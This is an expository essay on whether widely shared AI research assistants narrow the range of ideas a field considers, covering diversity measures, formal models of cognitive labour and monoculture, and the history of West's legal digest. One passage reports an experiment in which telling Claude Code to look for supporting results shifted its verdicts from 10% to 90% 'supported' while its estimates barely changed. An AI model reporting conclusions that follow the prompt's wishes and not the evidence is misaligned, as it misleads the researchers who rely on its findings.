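# Whether AI research assistants will narrow the range of ideas experts consider

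## What it means for a tool to narrow the range of ideas

An AI research assistant is an AI system that helps an expert find sources, propose ideas, analyse data or draft text, while the expert decides what to pursue. Scientists, lawyers and AI alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) increasingly use such assistants, and many of them use the same few general-purpose models. An assistant that shows a scientist five hypotheses when she would have thought of three broadens the range she considers. But if all her colleagues see the same five, their field as a whole may consider a narrower range, and none of them would notice from their own work alone.

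*Individual breadth* is the number of distinct ideas or sources that one expert considers. *Collective range* is the number and spread of distinct ideas or sources that a group of experts considers between them. *Narrowing* means a fall in collective range, whatever happens to individual breadth.

### Where an idea can drop out

In the autumn of 2026 the large AI companies published counts of what scientists do with their products. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, classified over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Work on ideas took a smaller share, but 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI, which published the study. In about 23% of the idea-related messages, scientists asked the model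 to propose the research question. In most of the rest, they brought a question or a half-formed idea and wanted help with it.

Use of Claude, Anthropic's model, shows a different pattern, clustering around data analysis. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of some 207,000 research sessions, found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in the company's programming tool. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), written for Google, draws on 15 million interactions with the Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. Specialised literature tools are less widely used. *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) reports a Springer Nature survey with over 10,400 responses, in which general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all the tools respondents named.

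An idea can drop out at each of these steps. If a search ranks the same papers first for everybody, the others go unread. A summary can leave out the one dissenting result. When a model proposes hypotheses, the ones it rarely generates don't get considered. In data analysis, methods could be lost even if people asked every question. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 programming sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

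In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) use a table to show how humans and AI divide the work, from unaided research to full automation. In the middle case, "vibe researching", AI agents review the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper, while the human generates ideas and controls quality. But Feng and Liu list convergent thinking among the dangers here, which makes sense only if ideas can also be lost during the reading and the design. Their table looks a little too tidy beside the ChatGPT figures, since a fair number of scientists already ask the model for research questions.

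The tool at the far end of the table is the *automated researcher*, an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets results largely on its own. Current systems come close to this in some respects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days, while people still judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a project in which the company and two partners used thousands of agents to search data from millions of brain cells and make the first selection of leads worth a scientist's attention.

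### Considered, pursued, cited, worded

Studies of narrowing measure at least four different things, and writers often quote a result about one of them as if it settled another.

The definition of collective range concerns the *ideas considered*, which are the hardest to observe because an idea that somebody weighed for ten minutes and dropped leaves no record. The *ideas pursued*, those that got time and money, are recorded in grants and papers. The range of ideas considered can change without a matching change in the range pursued. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers favoured ideas that resembled their own and prized likely truth over novelty. So a model might offer a wide range of ideas and scientists might still pursue a narrow one. The scientists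 surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a tilt toward safer questions, which would mean more ideas considered and perhaps less variety in those pursued. Nobody yet knows how large the gap is between the two ranges. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), Liao called it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

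Much of the evidence consists of *sources cited* because they are easy to count. But authors have barely read some of the works they cite, and they don't cite everything they read. A lawyer, for example, may leave out a case she found because it hurts her client.

*Wording* is the furthest removed from ideas. Two proposals can describe the same plan in different words, or different plans in similar words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how one measure of diversity can rise sharply without a clear rise in the number of distinct ideas. The researchers asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics, 50 times per model and topic, and then reworded the request. They turned each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing a text, built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When they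 told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions over which the pooled embeddings spread nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas (defined below) went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change well within chance.

### An invented field

A hypothetical field has 100 researchers and 20 possible approaches to its main problem. Each researcher considers 3 approaches, and the choices are spread evenly, so 15 people consider each approach. Once all the researchers use the same AI assistant, each considers 5 approaches, but they all consider the same 5. The middle column of figures below shows an intermediate stage, in which 60 researchers use the assistant and 40 carry on as before.

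| | Nobody uses it | 60 of 100 use it | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the average researcher considers | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Approaches that at least one researcher considers | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of all choices that fall on the assistant's five | 25% | 79% | 100% |
| Entropy, in bits | 4.32 | 3.41 | 2.32 |
| Effective number of approaches | 20 | 10.6 | 5 |

Individual breadth rises from 3 to 5 while the effective number of ideas falls from 20 to 5. A real field is more likely to be in the in-between stage, where the spread has fallen by almost half because only 6 people are now looking at each of the 15 approaches outside the assistant's list. This stage is easy to misread, because a survey would show researchers considering more approaches than before, and a literature search would still turn up all 20.

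Extra individual breadth does no harm in itself. If the assistant had given people different sets of five, spread evenly over the 20, breadth would have risen just as much and the effective number would have stayed at 20. Users' own impressions therefore can't settle whether a tool narrows the range of ideas across a group. When OpenAI asked scientists why they expected AI to speed up discovery, 14% of the reasons they gave concerned exploring a wider set of questions. That may well be true of each scientist, but it describes only individual breadth.

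### The measures

Diversity has three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) takes this division from earlier work in science policy. No measure in common use captures all three well, and most disputes about whether a field has narrowed stem at least partly from the choice of measure.

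**Entropy and the effective number of ideas.** Sort the ideas into categories and let *p*ᵢ be the share that falls in category *i*. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it is zero when every idea falls in one category. The effective number of ideas is 2 to the power H. If *n* categories have equal shares, H equals log₂ *n* and the effective number comes out at exactly *n*, which is why *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) treats it as the number of types in an imaginary, perfectly balanced collection. Each lost bit halves it. The invented field lost two bits, so it went from 20 to 10 to 5.

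The main weakness is that somebody has to define the categories, and small coding decisions can change the result a lot. In the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected to a request for a metaphor about time, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when responses offering several metaphors were excluded. An effective number near 2 can also mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea with many rare ones. Here one idea dominated, with time described as a river in 80.5% of all the responses. The formula also takes the shares as known and ignores how similar the categories are, as *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out, so five variants of one method count as much as five unrelated methods. The mathematical monograph *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) warns in general against attaching too much importance to a single number, and it helps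 to report the share of the most common idea as well.

**Concentration of citations.** The simplest measure of concentration is the share of all citations that go to, say, the most-cited 1% of papers. A fuller measure squares each paper's share of the citations and adds up the squares. Twenty equally cited papers score 0.05 and five score 0.20. One divided by this sum is again an effective number, but it gives more weight to popular items than entropy does. For the in-between stage of the invented field, it is 7.9, compared with 10.6 using entropy. The weakness of these measures is that they count papers rather than ideas. Ten papers may carry one idea, and some of a paper's citations may come from people who reject it. Concentration also changes when a field grows or a database adds journals, even if everyone reads the same papers as before.

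**Distance between embeddings.** A program can measure diversity without predefined categories by embedding each text as a vector, computing the cosine similarity of every pair (1 for vectors that point the same way, around 0 for unrelated ones) and averaging one minus that similarity. This mean pairwise distance is the most popular measure of its kind, but Su and colleagues advise against it. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one component of diversity and tested whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation between the mean pairwise distance and the true order was about half what it was on simulated data. Several alternatives did better, though none responded to one component alone. The mean distance also tracked balance well with one embedding model but poorly with another.

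The other problem is that embedding similarity isn't zero when two responses express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of about 0.11, while responses to the same request that express different ideas already score 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.7 therefore sounds high but may mean only that people were answering the same question. Embeddings can still be of some use for comparing research ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), human judges compared sets of research proposals, and their majority verdict matched the ranking by one embedding measure, the Vendi score, 87% of the time. The Vendi score uses all the pairwise similarities to calculate an effective number of distinct proposals, instead of averaging them.

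**Rate of duplicates.** This is the share of ideas that repeat an earlier one, where two ideas count as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a chosen cutoff. The cutoff can misclassify different ideas as duplicates. At 0.8, a common choice, it would do so for between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. The rate also depends on sample size, which is easier to miss. If ideas are drawn at random from 20 equally likely ones, about 20% of the first 10 draws will be repeats, compared with about 80% of the first 100, although the pool is the same. A duplicate rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate from another sample of equal size.

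The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items that appear on both by the number that appear on at least one. Two legal briefs that cite 10 cases each and share 4 of them cite 16 different cases, so they overlap by 4/16, or 0.25. Lists of unequal length distort the result, because a list of 5 items that all appear on a list of 20 also scores 0.25. The index gives a landmark decision that no competent lawyer could omit the same weight as an obscure one, so some overlap shows only that both authors know the law.

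### When agreement is justified

That last point applies to all of these measures. Experts also converge because an idea is right. Suppose researchers in the invented field had tried all 20 approaches without any assistant and 15 had failed. They would turn to the remaining 5, and the effective number of approaches they pursue would fall from 20 to 5, exactly as it did with the shared tool.

With the shared tool, the other 15 ideas were lost before anyone weighed them. In *justified agreement*, experts consider the alternatives and then agree because evidence or argument favours one idea. Counting the ideas that survive can't distinguish the two cases, so a study needs some record of how the experts converged: whether they did so before or after the decisive evidence, whether anyone can explain why the other ideas were rejected, and whether people reached the answer by separate routes. Separate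 routes matter because of *correlated errors*, mistakes that several people or systems make on the same cases more often than would happen by chance. If a hundred researchers ask one model and get one answer, their agreement is closer to a single opinion than to a hundred separate ones.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, analyse whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 independent runs, using the same data as 73 human teams that had already studied the question. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many model specifications as Codex. The agents' estimates were still close to the human ones, and the most common finding among both humans and agents was no clear effect. Agreement across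 so many methods is decent evidence that the data support that finding. The same agreement would be much weaker evidence if all 40 runs had used one method.

The exception was a composite scale of support for social policy, on which both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey items than the humans did. The agents' agreement with each other on that outcome confirms very little. The prompt was a cruder source of agreement. When it told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs declaring the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. A reader who saw only the verdicts would have seen strong agreement without knowing that the prompt had produced it.

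### What a study has to compare

"Narrow" is a comparative word, and a study of narrowing has to settle three comparisons before its numbers mean much.

The first question is whom to compare the tool's users with. The obvious reference group is people doing the same task without the tool, but a surprising amount of work leaves it out. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that keep doing so may be no less imaginative than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses as a baseline but gave up on using them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Relying on volunteers is also a problem. The scientists in OpenAI's study, for example, had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were already interested in AI. The comparison also has to reflect how many models a profession uses, because one model's responses are usually less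 varied than those of many models together. In the metaphor experiment, the responses of a single model spread over 17.4 directions on average, and those of all 15 models over 43.7. Testing one model will therefore overstate the danger if a profession uses several, and testing the pool will understate it if nearly everyone uses the same one.

The period a study covers also limits what it can show. A before-and-after comparison mixes the tool's effect with the effects of anything else that changed in those years, including new journals, new funding priorities and research fashions. An experiment that lasts an afternoon avoids this problem but can't show whether people return to their own ideas, or move further away from them, over a career. The tools also change quickly. Evans found that models without step-by-step reasoning converged on a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models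 explored a wider range of hypotheses. Findings about the older kind may therefore describe tools that few experts still use.

Studies skip quality more often than any other comparison. This matters because nonsensical answers can differ widely from one another, so a measure of spread rewards them. In the metaphor experiment, under the rewordings that raised diversity most, the fraction of responses that fitted no identifiable idea rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45, so part of the apparent gain may have been nonsense. One remedy is to count only the ideas that meet a minimum standard. The judges in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* checked that the proposals were coherent, on topic and plausible, which is a low standard. A higher one would be more expensive because experts would probably have to apply it. Evans found that automated graders agreed only weakly with scientists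 about which ideas were good. Without some judgment of quality, it is impossible to tell whether the 15 approaches that dropped out of the invented field were all dead ends or included the one that would have worked.

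## Models of why a shared tool could narrow a field's search, and when that does harm

Nobody in the invented field can tell in advance which of the 20 approaches would work, so it matters how many different ones researchers try. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. If ten researchers try ten different approaches, the chance that they all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten try the same approach, and a bad approach fails for everyone, that chance is 10%.

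The average number of successes is one in both cases. Variety helps because a field usually needs only one success. If ten labs find the same cure, the disease is still cured only once. An assistant that steered everyone to an approach with a 20% chance would double each researcher's chance of success but leave the field far worse off. The shared approach would need a 65% chance to match the field's odds with varied approaches.

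A similar calculation applies when experts estimate something and a group averages their answers. If *n* equally reliable advisers make independent errors with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors of any two advisers correlate at *r*, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is what one would get from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. One hundred advisers whose errors correlate at 0.3 therefore carry the information of about 3.3 independent ones. The first ten already provide 2.7, and no number of advisers gets past 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3. The formula concerns errors, so people who agree because they are right don't count against each other.

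### Why sensible scientists crowd together

Researchers in a field can all choose the same approach even without a shared tool. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods for finding it. They all agree that method I is more likely to work, so they all use it. If method II is the only one that would have worked, they never find the structure.

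Kitcher then asks how a planner would divide *N* chemists. Suppose *n* people working on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance given unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. Each extra person helps less than the one before. If at most one method can work, the best number to assign to method I is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

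With 100 chemists, *k* = 0.05, and methods with ultimate chances of 50% and 25%, the best split puts 57 chemists on method I and 43 on the weaker method. This split solves the problem 69% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone uses method I. It helps because adding the other 43 chemists to method I would barely raise its chance of success. Splitting stops being worthwhile when the field is small, when a method's chance of success rises slowly with effort, or when one method is much better than the other.

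In the second half of the argument, the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Crowding now lowers each person's odds, so some switch to method II. With the numbers above, they settle at 72 on method I and 28 on method II, and solve the problem 67% of the time, almost as often as under the planner.

Kitcher's chemists all hold the same opinion of the two methods, so identical advice from an AI assistant doesn't have to produce identical choices, as long as people can see how crowded each approach is and gain something by going elsewhere. But Kitcher concedes that real scientists don't know each method's probability of success precisely. In a large field, everyone can also get stuck on method I if the other method yields nothing until a critical mass of people work on it, because nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher's remedy is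 a lab director who can move a whole group at once.

### When an idea stops producing evidence

In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's network models, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates, 0.5 and 0.499, they don't know in advance. Each scientist always uses the method that currently looks better, judging by their own results and those of their contacts. Zollman compared groups in which everybody saw all the results with rings in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better method more often.

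The better method sometimes gives bad results at first by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone drops the method, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each researcher sees only their neighbors' results, somebody usually hasn't seen the bad ones and can keep testing the method. Ulcer research is a real example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing species poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the correct, bacterial explanation of ulcers for more than 20 years.

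The result depends on how easily scientists give up. When Zollman gave them very strong initial opinions, the order reversed and the fully connected group did best, because stubbornness kept both methods in use for long enough. Stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree. Groups benefit from *transient diversity*, which is variety that lasts until the evidence is in and then disappears. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to a range of mechanisms, including inertia in individuals and noise in communication. Later modellers objected that sparse networks have an advantage only under some settings, and that telling scientists to communicate less would be poor advice.

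A shared AI tool can have the same effect as full communication. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) study *monoculture*, a state in which most of a field relies on the same tool, method or assumption, so that its members share blind spots. In their model, people arrive one at a time and pick whichever of two options has the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone consults a single record, while otherwise people belong to separate groups that each have their own. They prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up unable to identify the better option with a single record than with separate ones.

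They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but not a decisive one. A tool can deliberately try options about which little is known, as large search and recommendation platforms already do. A minority of users who like risk, or who don't follow the recommendations, can also generate enough evidence for everyone else.

### A better tool and worse choices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared tool can cause a loss immediately. In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The paper proves that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though the two hires would have been better, on average, without it.

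The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own ranking, though less accurate, might have identified a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated. Using a separate ranking is valuable if, when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The other condition is that the second firm does better when the first firm is less accurate, because a less accurate first firm leaves better candidates behind.

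The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates and two firms, quality falls by about 4%, and with four candidates and three firms it falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Some patterns of error produce no loss, and under another a firm can do better by copying its competitor's ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a similar limit for firms that can choose whether to share a tool, where the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

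This reassurance doesn't carry over directly to research. A candidate can take only one job, so the second firm has to move down the list, and some exploration happens whether anyone wants it or not. Nothing similar forces labs to spread out, so a hundred of them can all pursue the same idea, though they may prefer not to for Kitcher's reasons.

### Cheap knowledge without the rare ideas

In the models so far, the shared tool has been accurate, or at least unbiased. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a tool that leaves out unusual ideas. Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample with the tails cut off, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge.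 People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to return to the tails when others neglect them.

That incentive doesn't fully protect the tails. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if the AI sample costs as much as the full one, 0.22 if the AI sample is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if it is half the price.

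These numbers depend heavily on the settings. The default AI sample stops 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which discards over 40% of the distribution. If it stops at two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. People can offset a steeper discount by updating faster on the value of each kind of sample. The decline gets worse over time only if each new generation assumes the range of ideas it inherits is the full range. Otherwise, the tails shrink once and then stop shrinking. Peterson therefore assumes, rather than shows, that AI output is narrow, and models the consequences.

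In a second model, knowledge can collapse even if AI output isn't narrow. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that people who work on their own problems also add a little to general knowledge, which benefits everyone. Good AI advice gives them much less reason to do that work. If the advice is accurate enough and people respond by cutting their effort sharply, general knowledge can eventually vanish while each person still gets good advice.

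*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the model's result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which that paper didn't measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. People could also avoid the harm by checking what they copy. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could learn from an AI system that tracked the population's average. They reproduced Rogers' paradox, an old result in which easy copying leaves a population no better off, because copying helps only while others still learn first-hand. The paradox disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

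### A landscape with many peaks

Research approaches usually share parts, unlike Kitcher's two methods, and a change that helps one approach can ruin another. The philosopher Michael Weisberg has criticised Kitcher's model with Ryan Muldoon. Weisberg's project *Division of Cognitive Labor* treats approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover by exploring. An *NK landscape* is a simulated terrain of this kind, in which each approach is a string of *N* yes-or-no choices and the contribution of each choice depends on *K* others. The terrain has many peaks, so a scientist can reach a point that no single change improves although a much better combination exists elsewhere.

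O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), placed 100 simulated scientists on a landscape with *N* = 20 and *K* = 5. In each round, a scientist might copy a more successful neighbour, consult an AI, or change one choice at random to see whether it helps. The shared AI passes on four of the 20 choices from a top performer, regardless of who asks. The personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and returns the one that best fits the rest of the scientist's approach. In one version of the model, consulting the AI replaces learning from colleagues, as in a literature search; in the other, it replaces the scientist's own exploration, as in data analysis.

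In the literature version, the community with the shared AI did well early, but it lost variety faster than a community without AI and got stuck on a mediocre solution. Personalising the AI prevented this when scientists consulted it a quarter of the time, but not when they consulted it three-quarters of the time. At that higher rate, a mixed community in which half the scientists had personalised AI and half had none outperformed all the others, including the community without AI. In the data-analysis version, the community with the shared AI always performed worst.

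Sameness explains only part of this. Late in a run, the AI has little left to suggest, but a scientist who asks it still uses up a round that could have gone to exploring. In the data-analysis version, scientists often rejected suggestions from the shared AI that didn't fit. This preserved some variety, but the community still stagnated, a harm that a study measuring only diversity would miss.

The findings depend on how rugged the landscape is. With *K* = 10, which makes it much more rugged, frequent use of the personalised AI helped. A more basic limitation is that the shared AI can pass on only what some scientist is already doing. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) keeps that assumption, with a tool that gives everyone the computational choices of the current best performer. O'Brien and colleagues' personalised AI can find combinations that nobody has tried,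 but only among the same four choices, and it fits them to one scientist at a time. Neither shared tool represents an assistant that proposes the same new combinations to everyone.

### The case for sharing a tool

The best-known theorem in favour of diversity is weak support for any of this. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers. The proof assumes that whenever a solution can be improved, somebody in the pool can improve it. In a large enough pool, the top performers are nearly all copies of one another, so they get stuck in the same place, while a big random group includes someone who can make the next improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, and that the theorem is not evidence about real groups. She seems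 right, but the theorem does describe what happens if ability comes in identical copies, which is unrealistic for a committee of human experts but less so for a hundred researchers using one model.

Hedden and Raghavan make the stronger point that human errors correlate too. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. Whether a tool helps can therefore depend on how correlated people's errors were without it. Suppose a tool halves the variance of each of 100 advisers' errors but raises the correlation between those errors to 0.3. The variance of the advisers' average rises about fifteenfold if their errors were independent before, but falls by about a quarter if they already correlated at 0.2.

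A shared tool can also combine many opinions. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate algorithms' estimates did best, the separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary single algorithm did worst. An AI system that draws on the whole literature might resemble the averaging algorithm, and could show an isolated expert work that her own contacts never mention. This is roughly why O'Brien and colleagues' shared AI helped at first. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to gather all the information that separate tools would have collected.

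Easier search may also make unusual ideas practical to pursue. In Kitcher's model, this amounts to a higher *k*. With the same two methods and a *k* of 0.005, effort raises the chance of success so slowly that all 100 chemists should use method I. If an assistant makes each chemist ten times as effective, the best split becomes 57 on method I and 43 on method II. The formula gives the best split for the field, but people may use the extra capacity to do more of the same.

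Diversity also has drawbacks. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Wu and O'Connor point out that the mechanisms that keep rival theories alive can also stop a field from agreeing quickly on a successful one. Some problems may also need less variety. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares some problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry to a landscape with a single peak, because they have one correct answer. This argument has limits, because a problem with one correct answer, such as what causes ulcers, can still have many possible approaches, most of which fail.

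### AI for public reasoning

The same disagreement has come up over plans to use AI to improve public reasoning, such as systems that research disputed claims and weigh the evidence for their users. The worry is that these systems would make people more accurate but their remaining errors more alike. A few providers could replace many sources, and products that look independent could run on a few similar models. Using only the most reliable sources doesn't solve this, because if those sources make the same mistakes, no others are left to correct them. Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to posts, relies on its users having different blind spots.

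Optimists reply that people already take many of their beliefs from one another, and that a good system could pool what they know more fairly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either side can be right. Each person starts with one piece of private information and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of their contacts. An AI system collects a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. The AI helps if beliefs end up closer to the unweighted average of all the original information than they would have without it.

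A system that updates quickly learns from beliefs it has just shaped, and no range of weightings then reliably improves learning across different social networks. Such a range exists if the system updates slowly enough. Separate systems for particular communities or topics improve learning in all the environments studied, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The model is somewhat biased against AI because no new information arrives after the start. A system that could look up evidence nobody in the network had might do better.

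### Conditions for harm

No single condition is enough in these models, but each can be checked against evidence.

1. Experts who use the tool make more similar choices, or more similar mistakes, than comparable experts who don't. If the non-users are just as alike, sharing the tool adds no new risk of this kind.
2. The tool is only moderately better than the experts' own judgment. Harm would show up as a higher success rate for each expert combined with a lower chance that anyone in the group succeeds, so a study has to measure both.
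3. Several approaches are plausible and the evidence hasn't settled which is best. For this situation the NK simulations predict that fields sharing a tool will move ahead early and fall behind later. Adopters who kept their lead for years would count against them.
4. Ideas that the tool leaves out stop producing evidence. It matters here whether anyone retests abandoned approaches, and whether the tool's users hear about it when a retest succeeds.
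5. Consulting the tool replaces people's own searching, and nearly everyone consults it often. Partly adopting fields should then outperform those that adopt fully.
6. The tool makes common ideas cheaper relative to rare ones. Peterson's mechanism needs this difference in price, and a tool that made both equally cheap wouldn't set it off.

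## How West key numbers and electronic search affected legal research

For most of the twentieth century, nearly all American lawyers looked for cases with the same printed index, published by the West company. They then moved to electronic databases within roughly a generation. Scholars who studied the change disagree about its effects, though writers often cite it as proof that a shared research tool shapes what experts think. Researchers can test that claim in two periods, when almost everyone used the index and after they gave it up, but the most quoted claims came mostly from people who had done no quantitative research.

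### How a digest worked

American courts follow precedent, so a lawyer needs earlier decisions on the point in dispute. Publishers bound those decisions by court and date, so nobody could find a subject by browsing the shelves. To let lawyers search by subject, West's editors read each published opinion and wrote a *headnote*, a short summary, for every point of law in it. They gave each headnote a *key number*, a code in West's classification of American law. West then printed the headnotes from many cases in order of key number, in sets of books called *digests*. A lawyer could look up a key number and find summaries of all the cases the editors had filed under it. The classification had more than 400 topics and about 100,000 key numbers (Kuh 2008, *Electronically Manufactured Law*).

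Suppose a client buys a dog that turns out to have mange. A lawyer who sees this as a contract problem opens the digest at the topic "Sales" and looks under the key numbers for warranties. Another lawyer, less sure where to begin, looks up "dogs" in the digest's index of ordinary words and is referred to Animals 1.5(4), the key number for dogs as property. Either way, the lawyer reads the headnotes, chooses some cases, fetches the volumes and reads the opinions. The lawyer then updates the research using a supplement at the back of the digest volume, a set of interim pamphlets and Shepard's, a separate series of books that lists what later courts did with each case. Kuh's outline of the process has eleven steps, the first of which is a trip to the library.

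Lawyers therefore had to pick a category before they saw any cases, and they could easily miss a case that an editor had filed somewhere unexpected. They also read the editor's description of a case before the judge's own words. They could instead start from a treatise or a case they already knew, but this often led them back to the digest, because they could use one good case's key numbers to find others.

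### The universe of thinkable thoughts

The best-known claim about this system is that lawyers eventually mistook West's classification for the law itself, and that it came to define a world of "thinkable thoughts". Robert Berring, a law librarian at Berkeley, argues this in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts* (2000). He traces West's categories to William Blackstone, who organized English custom and court practice into a set of lectures at Oxford in the eighteenth century. Christopher Columbus Langdell built Harvard's first-year law course on similar lines after 1870, and the seven main divisions of West's digest closely resemble his subjects. Students learned the categories in class and met them again in the library. Some became judges and wrote opinions in the same terms, and West's editors then classified those opinions.

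Berring first heard that phrase from Daniel Dabney, who later worked in research and development at West. *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research* (Custer, 2010) quotes a 2007 article in which Dabney says that an idea with no place in the key number system "becomes an unthinkable thought". Dabney was defending the system. Its editors create headings only for ideas already present in the cases, a principle indexers call *literary warrant*. On this view, any tendency of the digest to look backwards comes from case law itself.

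In *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989), Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic argued that the standard legal indexes, including West's digest, reproduce the categories of existing law and so make arguments for reform hard to find. Suppose, for example, that an index has separate headings for race discrimination and sex discrimination, and an employer promotes Black men and white women but no Black women. A lawyer for one of the Black women will find plenty of cases under each heading but few like her client's. She may conclude that the law doesn't cover the complaint, or argue it as whichever kind of discrimination fits better.

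An index surely can make some cases harder to find. The claim that this also limited what lawyers could think is much less certain. Kuh takes that claim seriously but concedes that most writing of this kind rests on historical analogy, personal experience and anecdote.

Peter Schanck, another law librarian, drew the opposite conclusion from the same sort of evidence. In 1990 he wrote that in his experience key numbers and headnotes had had "little or no impact" on the content of American law or on anyone's understanding of it. Custer later surveyed the lawyers of Douglas County, Kansas, about Schanck's assertions, and their answers supported Schanck. Lawyers can reliably say whether they use the digest. But Berring argues that people who grow up with a classification don't notice it, so their saying that it never constrained them is weak evidence.

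Custer's stronger evidence against Dabney concerns "dog law", which Dabney had described as a category with no place in the digest that became possible only when computers let lawyers search for any word they liked. Custer found a 1927 annotation on the constitutionality of "dog laws", several older books on the subject and more than eighty law review articles from before 1980 that used the term. So even if the digest had no heading for dog law, it didn't stop lawyers from thinking and writing about it for decades.

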